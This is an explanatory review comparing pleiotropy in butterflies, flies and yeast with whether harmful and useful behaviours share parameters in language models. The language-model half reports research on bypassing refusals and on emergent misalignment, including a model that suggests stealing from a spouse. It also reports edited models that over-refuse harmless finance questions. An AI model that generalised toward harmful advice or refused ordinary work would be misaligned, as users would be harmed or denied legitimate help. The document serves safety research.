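Selection on size soon produced butterflies with combinations of large and small eyespots not seen in the starting population. Selection on colour could make both eyespots blacker or both more golden, by two to three standard deviations. But ten generations of selection to make one eyespot blacker and the other more golden produced no butterfly with one black and one gold eyespot.

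The genetic correlations alone do not predict such a large difference. If two traits have equal genetic variances, the heritable variation for separating them is proportional to 1 minus their correlation. That gives 0.42 for size and 0.32 for colour, so colour should have separated about three-quarters as readily as size. However, the estimated correlation for colour has a standard error of 0.15, so the true correlation could be above 0.9, in which case the breeder's equation would predict very slow separation.

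Allen and colleagues think the explanation lies in how the wing develops. Cells at the centre of each eyespot release a chemical signal that spreads outwards, and its strength largely determines the spot's size. The signal from each centre can change independently. Colour depends on how the surrounding tissue responds to the signal. Cells turn black above one concentration and gold above a lower one. These thresholds seem to be the same across a large part of the wing, so a mutation that alters them changes several eyespots at once.

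To test this, the team pierced the developing wings where no eyespot normally forms, which caused an extra one to form. The extra eyespot was blacker in lines selected for black eyespots and more golden in lines selected for gold. Selection had therefore changed how the tissue responded even in a part of the wing it had not targeted.

Other species in the genus fit this explanation. Eyespots on the same wing often differ in size but seem to share a colour composition, although colour varies between species. Natural selection may never have favoured differently coloured eyespots on the same wing, so this pattern does not prove that they are impossible.

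The result also has other possible explanations. Past natural selection may have favoured certain combinations of eyespot sizes and built up associations between alleles that later broke down easily. Or the starting population may by chance have included rare alleles for changing the size of individual eyespots but none for changing their colour. The use of different wing surfaces in the size and colour experiments is unlikely to explain the result, because selection on the forewing eyespots also separated the sizes of the hindwing eyespots used in the colour experiment.

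### A change that did not last

In an experiment on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, selection separated two traits, but the separation was unstable. The experimenters studied the relation between wing size and the length of one wing vein. This relation is nearly the same in 111 species of fruit flies and their relatives, although the species have been evolving separately for at least 50 million years.

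The length of the vein, Y, and the size of the wing, X, follow a power law, Y = aXᵇ, which is a straight line with slope b on logarithmic scales. At the start, b was about 1.09 in females, so a wing that was 10 per cent larger had a vein about 10.9 per cent longer.

The slope describes how vein length changes with wing size across a population, so a single fly has no slope. The experimenters bred from large flies with relatively long veins and small flies with relatively short ones to make the slope steeper, and from the opposite combinations to make it shallower. Each generation, they measured about 100 flies of each sex in each line and bred from 20.

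After 26 generations, the slope in females was 1.42 in the lines selected for a steeper relation and 0.78 in those selected for a shallower one. These values are at the edges of the range among the 111 species. The flies therefore had enough heritable variation for selection to change a relation that had hardly changed in tens of millions of years.

When the experimenters stopped selecting, the slopes moved quickly back towards their original value. This may be partly because selection had built up associations between alleles of different genes, which reproduction then broke up by reshuffling the chromosomes. The experimenters estimated that this could explain at most about 20 per cent of the change in males and 14 per cent in females, although the margins of error were larger than the estimates.

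Natural selection for better wings is also an unlikely explanation. In separate lines, the experimenters had selected for longer or shorter veins at every wing size, which changed the constant a but not the slope. Average vein length changed by 6 to 9 per cent in seven generations, then hardly changed during 16 generations without selection. Those wings were further from the normal shape than the wings of the flies with altered slopes. If unusual wings had been a serious handicap in the laboratory, the change in vein length should have disappeared too.

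By ruling out alternatives, the experimenters concluded that the alleles that altered the slope probably harmed some other trait, which they did not identify. Later mutations might have compensated for the harm if selection had continued for much longer, but after 26 generations of selection, the flies still lost the new slope once selection stopped.

The new slope also depended on nutrition. When the experimenters starved larvae from the selected lines late in development, the difference in slope between the steep and shallow lines fell from 0.27 to 0.02. The selected alleles probably acted during the last period of growth, which starvation cuts short.

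### Selection that acts through other traits

Hidden harmful effects like these might also explain why fly wings have changed so little over much longer periods. Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, compared more than 900 species whose common ancestor lived about 185 million years ago. Differences in wing shape between families were about 10,000 times smaller than genetic drift alone would have produced, given how often mutations alter the wing.

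One proposed explanation is that most mutations that change wing shape also harm something else. Rohner and Berger tested this in 71 genetic lines of another fly, *Sepsis punctum*. They found no link between wing shape and life span, development speed, survival to adulthood, body size or early reproduction. They note that their experiment could have missed a weak link.

A much larger experiment did find one. Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, placed each fruit fly in a vial with a mate and a competitor of its own sex. The mate and the competitor both had a mutation that causes brown eyes, so the red-eyed offspring belonged to the fly under test. The researchers scored 91,632 offspring and had complete wing and reproduction records for 1,806 flies.

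Flies whose wings were further from the average shape had less reproductive success, a pattern called stabilising selection. This selection was about ten times stronger in males than in females, which could explain why Rohner and Berger, who measured reproduction in females, did not see it.

Brändén and De Lisle argue that flies with unusual wings reproduce less successfully because the mutations behind those wings also damage other traits, and that wing shape itself probably makes little difference in these conditions. They point out that the flies live in small vials where they hardly need to fly, and that their population has had more than 500 generations to adapt to laboratory life. Selection was also strongest on the aspects of shape that varied most, as a model of such indirect selection predicts. Flies that lacked certain cross-veins had clearly abnormal wings but showed no loss of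 reproductive success, though there were only 29 of them, too few to rule out a moderate loss.

The researchers then put their estimate into a simple model of long-term evolution to see whether selection of this strength could keep wings so similar. It could, but the best match required an effective population size of only about 140, with an upper limit near 5,000, whereas some estimates for *Drosophila melanogaster* exceed a million. The model also assumes that every species has the same ideal wing shape, an assumption the researchers find untenable.

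*Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) suggests that the other trait may be wing size. Cai simulated populations of 500 flies in which every mutation affected wing size and 24 measures of shape, in proportions taken from real mutations. Selection acted only on size, but over 20,000 generations, strong selection slowed the divergence of all 24 shape measures about a hundredfold.

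Measurements of real fruit flies provide some support. Selection on a trait tends to use up its genetic variation, so Cai compared the variation present in the flies with the amount that mutation adds each generation. The ratio was 72 for wing size, the lowest of all 25 traits, and the median for the shape measures was 347.

A hundredfold slowdown is much smaller than the ten-thousandfold gap. Cai notes that the strength of selection in the simulation was arbitrary and that stronger selection would slow the evolution of shape further. But Brändén and De Lisle found selection against unusual shapes even after accounting for wing size, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least in their flies. Neither paper identifies the genes or traits that constrain wing shape.

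### How many traits a mutation affects

Zhang brings together counts from several species:

| Organism | Source of variation | Traits measured | Median number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Chromosome regions that differ between strains | 70 skeletal traits | 6 |
| Stickleback | Chromosome regions that differ between species | 54 measures of body shape | 1 |
| Yeast | Deleted genes | 279 features of the cell | 7 |
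| Nematode worm | Silenced genes | 44 features of the early embryo | 4 |
| Mouse | Deleted genes | 308 traits of form and function | 6 |
| Human | Single-letter differences in DNA | 558 traits | 2 |

In all these surveys, most genes or variants affect a few traits, and a small number affect many. Two human genes each affect 123 of the 558 traits. A gene that influences one trait in a group is also more likely to influence others in that group.

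These counts can be too high, because a survey of chromosome regions may treat several neighbouring genes as one. Perhaps more often, they are too low, because researchers miss effects that are too small to measure. Zhang gives an example with an effective population size of one million, in which selection could act on a 0.001 per cent change in a trait. Almost no laboratory method could detect that change. A mutation that seems to affect two traits may therefore affect many more, some of them strongly enough for selection to act on it.

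The number matters because of an argument known as the cost of complexity. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Another point represents the best possible organism, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction, which almost always changes every trait at least slightly. The more dimensions there are, the less likely a random step of a given length is to bring the organism closer to the best point.

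In 2000 H. Allen Orr used this model to calculate that the rate of adaptation falls steeply as the number of traits grows, so complex organisms should adapt more slowly than simple ones. Orr assumed that every mutation affects every trait. If each mutation affects a fixed proportion of traits instead, the slowdown is weaker but still occurs.

The result depends more heavily on another assumption, about how the size of a mutation changes with the number of traits it affects. Zhang writes the relation as

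T = anᵇ

where T is the total size of the mutation's effects, n is the number of traits it affects, and a and b are constants. Orr assumed that b is 0, so that a mutation with more effects has weaker ones. If b is 0.5, the average effect on each trait stays the same. Measurements give about 0.60 for yeast and 0.72 for the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, which means that mutations affecting more traits also tend to affect each of them more strongly. With b at 0.60, a mutation that affects 16 traits changes each by about 15 per cent more than one that affects four.

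When b is greater than 0.5, adaptation is fastest at an intermediate number of traits, so some pleiotropy may speed it up. In *Arabidopsis*, variants with an intermediate number of effects showed the strongest signs of recent selection, as this version of the theory predicts. But nobody knows whether real organisms have more or less pleiotropy than would be best for adaptation. The values of b also depend on the measured counts, and biologists still disagree about how far those counts reflect the limits of their instruments.

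### How evolution separates the effects of a gene

Evolution can change when and where a gene acts. If a protein is useful in one tissue or environment and harmful in another, selection can favour mutations that reduce its production only where it does harm, without changing the protein itself.

Qian, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *The Genomic Landscape and Evolutionary Resolution of Antagonistic Pleiotropy in Yeast*, looked for genes of this kind. They used nearly 5,000 yeast strains, each with its own short DNA barcode and each lacking one gene that yeast can survive without. They grew all the strains together in six media and counted the barcodes at the beginning and the end. If a strain outgrew normal yeast in some medium, the gene it lacked was harmful there.

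In each medium, between 147 and 643 of the missing genes appeared to be harmful. Some of these results were false because strains in the collection had picked up other helpful mutations. The team deleted 24 of the genes again in fresh yeast and confirmed only 11. After correcting for such errors, they estimated that about 630 genes, or 13.6 per cent of those they tested, help in some environments and harm in others. Testing more media would probably have revealed more of these genes.

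The team then asked whether yeast that had adapted to a particular environment produced less of the proteins that were harmful there. One of the genes, PDR17, helps move fatty molecules within the cell. In the laboratory strain, it was useful in a medium with added ethanol but harmful in one based on glycerol. Strains with a history of living in such environments used the gene less in glycerol than in ethanol, and the strain adapted to glycerol reduced its use the most. Zhang reports that over 80 per cent of the genes tested showed signs that the conflict had been resolved in this way. That figure comes from a small set of confirmed genes from the sample of 24, so it is not an estimate for the whole genome.

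Most of the regulatory changes involved mutations elsewhere in the genome, not in the DNA beside the gene. Such mutations can alter the activity of many genes at once, so this solution may sometimes create its own side effects.

Yadav, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Differential Regulation of Antagonistic Pleiotropy in Synthetic and Natural Populations*, compared how well yeast grew in favourable and stressful conditions. Genes with opposite effects in the two conditions were common in the offspring of laboratory crosses but absent in strains from nature. The researchers concluded that evolution had reduced these conflicts in natural populations. Crossing two strains may bring some of these conflicts back by breaking up combinations of alleles that selection had assembled.

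A cell can also move a protein to a place where it does no harm. The yeast protein MIG1 switches off other genes, but only when it is inside the nucleus. In the laboratory strain, MIG1 is useful in a medium rich in glucose but harmful in one that imitates oak sap. A strain adapted to oak keeps MIG1 inside the nucleus when glucose is plentiful and outside it in the oak medium.

Regulation of this kind works when the useful and harmful effects occur at different times or in different places. It does not help if a single protein must do two jobs at once and each job requires a different structure. Gene duplication can solve that problem. A copying error sometimes leaves an organism with two copies of a gene, and one copy can then change while the other keeps its original function.

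An enzyme in the leaf-eating monkey *Pygathrix nemaeus* is a well-studied example. In most mammals, this enzyme breaks down both single-stranded and double-stranded RNA. The first activity aids digestion, while the second probably defends against viruses. An ancestor of the monkey acquired a second copy of the enzyme's gene. One copy still breaks down double-stranded RNA, but the other became better at digesting single-stranded RNA in the monkey's acidic small intestine.

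The protein made by that second copy has since acquired nine changes, each of which reduces its activity against double-stranded RNA. At least some of these changes were necessary for the improvement in digestion. With only one copy of the gene, selection would probably have eliminated all nine, because each would have weakened the other function.

Researchers have watched a similar process in the bacterium *Salmonella enterica*, starting with a gene that performed two tasks poorly. The gene duplicated, and in later generations one copy became better at the first task and another at the second. A single gene could also improve at both tasks, but duplications happened often enough to make two specialised genes the more likely result.

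The best way to separate traits may therefore depend on why a gene affects several of them. In yeast, genes that matter in more environments play a part in more of the cell's processes through the same molecular function, and do not have more functions on average. Changes in regulation can separate the effects in many such cases, whereas duplication is most useful when one protein has two conflicting functions.

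In fruit flies, genotypes with high fitness in males tend to have low fitness in females. Selection can reduce this conflict between the sexes by making a gene more active in the sex that benefits from it. It can also favour dominance that differs by sex, so that each allele is dominant in the sex it helps and recessive in the other.

### Whether any constraint is permanent

Zhang lists as an open question whether pleiotropy ever limits evolution permanently or only delays it. Evolution can remove some conflicts that once looked fixed, through gene regulation and duplication, but biologists do not yet know which conflicts it could never resolve. The butterfly experiment does not settle this for eyespot colour, because it lasted only ten generations and relied mainly on alleles already in the population. A new mutation that changed the colour threshold around a single eyespot might have made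 separation possible.

Long periods without change are also ambiguous. Fly wings have kept similar shapes for tens of millions of years, far longer than a simple shortage of genetic variation would explain. Every available mutation that changes the wing might have a harmful side effect. Alternatively, selection might steadily favor a particular wing shape, or some other trait that the same genes affect. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to identify the other trait and test whether a mutation could change the wing without harming that trait.

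Some mutations might also make later mutations less pleiotropic, for example by giving each eyespot its own colour threshold. Selection for such mutations is probably very weak, because they don't benefit the individual that first carries them. They help only if a descendant later acquires a useful mutation that would otherwise also have done harm.

Qian and colleagues also found that evolution resolves these conflicts more slowly in small populations, where chance has more influence on which alleles spread. They therefore expect multicellular organisms to carry more unresolved conflicts than yeast, whose effective population size is around ten million. In vertebrates, where the figure is closer to 100,000, a conflict could last a very long time even if it is not permanent.

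## Do harmful and useful behaviours use the same parameters in language models?

Harmful and useful behaviours in language models share many of their parameters. But one well-studied harmful behaviour, complying with harmful requests, also depends on a tiny set of weights that most useful behaviours don't need. Researchers found this set by deleting weights and checking which behaviours changed.

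### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) investigated which weights language models need to write harmful answers. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, which have about 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters respectively. All three normally refuse harmful requests, but they can still write harmful answers when someone gets around the refusals.

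They began with 412 harmful requests, and answers from a copy of each model whose refusals they had disabled. For every weight w they computed a score:

s = w × ∂L/∂w

Let L be the loss on the harmful answer, and let a weight's score be s = w · ∂L/∂w. Deleting the weight means setting it to zero, which changes the loss by about −s to first order. For example, if w is 0.5 and the slope ∂L/∂w is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so deleting the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely.

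Weights that support the harmful answer get negative scores, and weights that suppress it get positive scores. The team averaged each weight's score over all the examples and listed the weights with the most negative averages.

Some of those weights also support ordinary tasks. To protect those tasks, the team scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign of the score, because a weight with a strong influence in either direction may be worth keeping. They removed every weight that ranked high on this second list from the first list, then set the weights left on the first list to zero. They chose the cut-offs on separate requests, to keep as much factual accuracy as possible while reducing harmful answers to a low level.

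In Llama, the first list held the 0.004 per cent of weights that ranked highest for harm, and the protected list held the 0.07 per cent that ranked highest for ordinary tasks. Orgad and colleagues report deleting about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of a model's weights, or five to ten in every million, after excluding those on the protected list. If that range holds for Llama, roughly three-quarters or more of its top-ranked harm weights were also important for ordinary tasks, and the result depends on the minority that were not.

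### What the deletion removed and what it cost

Deleting those weights removed most of the harmful answers. The team scored answers from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for a full and specific harmful one. In a test that bypassed the refusals, Llama's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 68 to 64 per cent. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's harm score fell from 0.17 to almost zero, and its TriviaQA accuracy from 69 to 65 per cent. Across five other ways of bypassing the refusals, the reduction in harm ranged from 32 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

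Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Deleting the same number of random weights, matched for size and position in the network, changed almost nothing. Deleting the weights that ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harm less, especially in the Qwen models.

On the standard benchmarks, scores fell most for following instructions. Some overlap here is unsurprising, because complying with a harmful request is partly a matter of following instructions. The altered models also became too cautious. On harmless questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2 to 70 per cent. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but the 14-billion-parameter model now began 73 per cent of its replies with an apology and the larger one 46 per cent. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and the deletion seems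 to have affected their responses to harmless questions on related topics.

An increase in refusals cannot explain the whole effect. When the team also disabled the refusal mechanism, the altered models often answered harmful requests with repetitive or incoherent text, but still answered trivia questions coherently.

The models also kept most of their ability to reason about harm. On a five-point scale, the score for explaining why a request was harmful fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But when asked whether a request was harmful, Llama wrongly answered yes for 32 per cent of harmless requests, up from 2 per cent. The knowledge behind the harmful answers also survived, since a little fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of the harmful behaviour.

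Different kinds of harmful behaviour shared weights. The team found the weights for one category, such as writing malicious software, using only examples that did not touch a second category, such as hate speech. Deleting those weights substantially reduced harmful answers in the second category too. The sets deleted for two harmful categories overlapped considerably, while their overlap with a set found using trivia questions was close to zero. The low overlap with the trivia set is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method had already excluded weights that ordinary tasks need.

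### How the separation develops during training

Harmful and useful behaviours were much easier to separate in this way in models that had gone through safety training. When the team allowed TriviaQA accuracy to fall by at most five percentage points, the best deletion they found cut harmful answers by 92 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 48 per cent in the version from before safety training.

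The developers of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, published versions from several stages of its training, so Orgad and colleagues could follow the change. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers they achieved within the same five-point limit. They disabled the refusal mechanism only in the last three versions, which had been trained as assistants.

| Stage of training | Reduction with refusal mechanism in place | Reduction with refusal mechanism disabled |
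|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 37% | – |
| Further training on selected text | 46% | – |
| Training on long documents | 70% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the deletion worked mostly by making the model refuse more, so much of the benefit disappeared when the team disabled refusals. From preference training onwards, most of the benefit remained without refusals. Raising the limit from five points to ten increases the reductions in the right-hand column to 94 and 96 per cent for the last two stages, but the supervised version stays at 39 per cent.

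Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training gathers the weights behind harmful answers into a smaller and more separate set. They admit that they did not run a controlled experiment, so the effect could come from additional training of any kind. Mistral-7B-Instruct provides some evidence against this explanation. Its developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training, and with refusals disabled, the deletion cut its harmful answers by only 12 per cent.

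The early versions of OLMo 3 show that a harmful behaviour may be separable from a useful one even when deleting weights fails to separate them. All the versions are the same network with different weights, so an early version can become the late version with its harm weights deleted. Further training followed by deletion produces that result, although deletion alone does not.

The results also depended on model size. Among Qwen2.5 models that had been through safety training, the team could not separate harmful answers from factual accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters. They could at 7 billion, but with a significant trade-off, and they separated the two best at 14 and 32 billion. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that the gradients of different tasks interfere less in larger networks.

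### Deleting emergent misalignment in advance

Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to emergent misalignment, using three sets of 6,000 examples of bad advice, one each on medicine, extreme sports and risky investments. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one set, had it answer the other 1,000 questions, and used its answers to choose which weights to delete. They then deleted those weights from the original model and fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples.

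An answer to an open-ended question counted as emergent misalignment if it was harmful, coherent and unrelated to the topic of the fine-tuning. Deleting the weights before fine-tuning reduced such answers in every model and on every topic. In one example, both models had learned to give bad medical advice, and a user complained of being fed up with their husband. The ordinary fine-tuned model suggested stealing from him, while the model with the deleted weights suggested couples therapy.

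Both models learned the bad medical advice equally well, even on the questions the team had used to choose the weights. The deletion therefore limited how far the lesson spread without stopping the model from learning it, so the narrow and broad behaviours do not depend on exactly the same weights.

Deleting the weights chosen with one topic often reduced emergent misalignment from another, so the three kinds of training seem to use some of the same weights. These differ from the weights used to comply with harmful requests, since deleting those reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by much less. In some cases, deletion also harmed useful abilities. For example, deleting the weights chosen with the extreme-sports examples made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model noticeably worse at programming.

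### The case for entanglement

Orgad and colleagues also used the same procedure on 1,000 trivia questions to try to delete factual knowledge. In all three models, harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy. The researchers suggest that factual recall relies on general language circuits that many behaviours share. A simpler explanation is that a harmful answer scores highly only if it contains specific and relevant information, so a model that has lost factual knowledge will score worse even if the two abilities use separate weights. In the biological comparison, this would be a vertical link. It would also explain the asymmetry, since answering trivia questions does not require the ability to give harmful answers.

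The method shows that certain weights are necessary for a behaviour, but not that they are sufficient. When Orgad and colleagues deleted everything except the harm weights, the model stopped working. The full mechanism for writing a harmful answer includes grammar, planning and knowledge, which useful answers also need.

The weights the method identifies are not the only ones that matter. The team disabled Llama's refusals in two different ways, with similar effects on its behaviour, yet the two sets of deleted weights overlapped by only 0.02 per cent. Deleting quite different weights can therefore make a behaviour fail in the same way, so little overlap between the weights found for two behaviours does not prove that the behaviours are independent.

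The harm weights are also scattered across layers. Five to seven consecutive layers were enough to disable refusals, but no similarly short stretch accounted for harmful answers. In the Qwen models, even deleting the harm weights in half of the layers had less effect than deleting them in all layers.

Chindemi and Grewe use the term weight entanglement for cases where several functions depend on overlapping sets of parameters, so that nobody can select or change one function alone. They accept that tasks can share a component, provided the same identifiable parameters do that component's job in every context. For example, a component that estimates motion could usefully serve many tasks. Deleting its parameters should then impair only the tasks that use it, and retraining them should change only those tasks.

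By this standard, the deletion experiments have mixed results. They damage harmful answers far more than most other abilities, as the test requires, but they also damage answers to harmless financial questions. In Llama, the team could not remove the ability to detect harmful requests without damaging factual accuracy and coherence. Orgad and colleagues also cite Ponkshe and colleagues (2026), who looked for directions in the space of weights specific to safety and found no clean separation.

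Chindemi and Grewe write that when fine-tuning seems to destroy an ability, the parameters behind it may be intact but no longer in use. They point to models that lost some abilities after fine-tuning but partly recovered them when researchers translated the prompts into another language. A loss of performance after training therefore doesn't prove that two behaviours compete for the same weights.

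### Separating memory from reasoning

Whether two behaviours appear to share parameters also depends on how researchers divide up the network. In an earlier example, one behaviour had the gradient (1, 1) and the other had (1, −1). Each behaviour depends on both weights, but if we describe the network by the sum and the difference of the weights, each depends on only one of those two numbers. A search that examines weights one at a time could miss this separation.

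In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divided the network into directions of this kind. They wanted to stop a model from reciting passages of its training data word for word without damaging its other abilities. They found the right directions using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values.

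The loss on a single memorised passage curves sharply along a few directions in parameter space, but these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the other passages' directions. The average curvature in each of these directions is then only 0.1. If every passage also has a curvature of 1 in a shared direction, the average there is 1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore more likely to store individual memories, and those with high average curvature are more likely to support general skills.

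The team wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each v is a pattern in the matrix's inputs, and each u is a pattern in the gradients at its outputs. Each pairing of a u with a v is a component, and C gives the amount of each component. The product of the two patterns' strengths estimates the component's curvature. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, the team kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

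Before the edit, the model completed 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4 per cent. On a separate set of famous quotations, the rate fell to 16 per cent, against 60 per cent for an earlier method that needs examples of what to forget. The edited model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity, a measure of its average uncertainty about the next word, rising from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other tasks varied widely:

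| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Word-for-word recitation could thus be separated almost completely from logical reasoning, but only partly from factual recall and arithmetic. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 per cent on naming a company's chief executive, but hardly changed on common facts such as a country's largest city.

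The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or whether precise calculation depends on directions that few other tasks use. Either way, a developer who used this edit to prevent recitation would also lose some useful skills. A more selective edit might keep them, since this one deleted all the low-curvature components in the chosen layers without checking what each one did.

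The edit also helps to interpret the failed attempt to isolate factual knowledge. The edit substantially lowered factual recall but barely affected logical reasoning, so facts are more entangled with some of a model's abilities than with others.

### Neurons with one job

Researchers have recently made strong claims about a larger unit, the neuron, which has thousands of weights. In a language model, a neuron computes one number, its activation, from its inputs and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the model's running internal state. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, which researchers usually attributed to superposition, so many had concluded that single neurons were a poor guide to what a model was doing.

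In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was largely mistaken. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. In the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these cases had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata warned that the figures depend on what counts as a single job and on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats.

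Other work from 2026 supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can describe a model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with features extracted by training a second network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, concludes that researchers can briefly describe what neurons do and predict when they will fire.

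In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what each neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But the same neuron can still contribute to unrelated topics at different times. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. Although this neuron has a single, clear function, deleting it could affect answers about both the Bible and computer security.

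A neuron with one meaning can therefore still serve both harmful and useful behaviours. For example, a neuron for a chemical term may help with both a safety lesson and a dangerous recipe. If the neuron findings hold, they will make it easier to see which concepts a behaviour uses, and perhaps to find any neurons that serve only the harm, but they do not show that such neurons exist for any particular harm. Behaviours that share neurons could still be separable, because Orgad and colleagues deleted individual weights and left the rest of each neuron in place.

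Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they compared fine-tuned models with the originals, including some with emergent misalignment, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A harmful behaviour built from existing functions would share them with the behaviours that already used them.

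Features may also overlap outside the neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a model near its full capacity probably compresses features in the internal state that all its layers read and write, rather than in its neurons. If so, changing one well-understood neuron could still disturb other features that overlap with its output.

Larger models may not be simpler to work with. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did, 22 per cent compared with 38, but about twenty times as many neurons in total.

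Some researchers reject the broader claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the leading models is understood.

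## Why does training sometimes prefer the broader, harmful lesson?

Models sometimes learn a broad, harmful lesson because it fits the training data better than the narrow lesson the data seems to teach, and requires a smaller change to the model. In the best-studied case, researchers trained a model to learn only the narrow lesson. When they removed the loss term that kept it narrow and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned. Researchers still disagree about why the broad lesson fits better with a smaller change.

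### From insecure code to bad medical advice

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, puts the rate of harmful answers at 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The apparent purpose of the code therefore affected what the model learned, as did the code itself.

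Experts surveyed before publication had failed to predict this result. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) then produced a stronger effect by training on bad advice instead of code. After fine-tuning on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or investments, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to general questions between 18 and 39 per cent of the time. More than 99 per cent of its answers were coherent, so the harm was not just a sign of a broken model. The team mostly trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, but training all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model had a similar effect, so an adapter's limited capacity does not explain why the lesson spreads.

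### Isolating the narrow lesson

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why a model trained on bad medical advice learns more than just to give bad medical advice. In their early results, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of such advice gave bad answers to medical questions about 60 per cent of the time and misaligned answers to general questions about 40 per cent of the time.

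Mixing in good advice from other fields did not make the model learn only to give bad medical advice. It still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. With a smaller share, it learned neither the narrow lesson nor the broad one well. At about twelve parts good advice to one part bad, general misalignment fell to zero, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

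The team succeeded by changing the loss. They wrote matching questions in other fields, such as finance, and added a KL penalty on those questions:

total loss = L(medical) + λ × KL(other fields)

L(medical) is the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice. The KL term measures how far the model's word probabilities in other fields have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. With a heavy penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

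Some models trained with a lighter penalty (a smaller λ) learned the broad lesson too weakly for the test to detect. They also gave no misaligned general answers at first, but became broadly misaligned when the team scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. Models trained with the heavier penalty stayed narrow under the same scaling.

Mixing harmless examples into the training data can also work if developers choose them carefully. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, selected harmless examples that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned models did. Adding 5 per cent of such data to a different medical dataset cut general misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model from about 20 to 1.5 per cent, while bad medical advice stayed at about 52 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training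 run.

In these experiments, bad medical advice stands in for the useful capability because it is the behaviour the developers trained for. The broad misalignment is the side effect. Gradient descent can produce a model that gives bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned if the developers change the loss or the data.

### Comparing the two solutions

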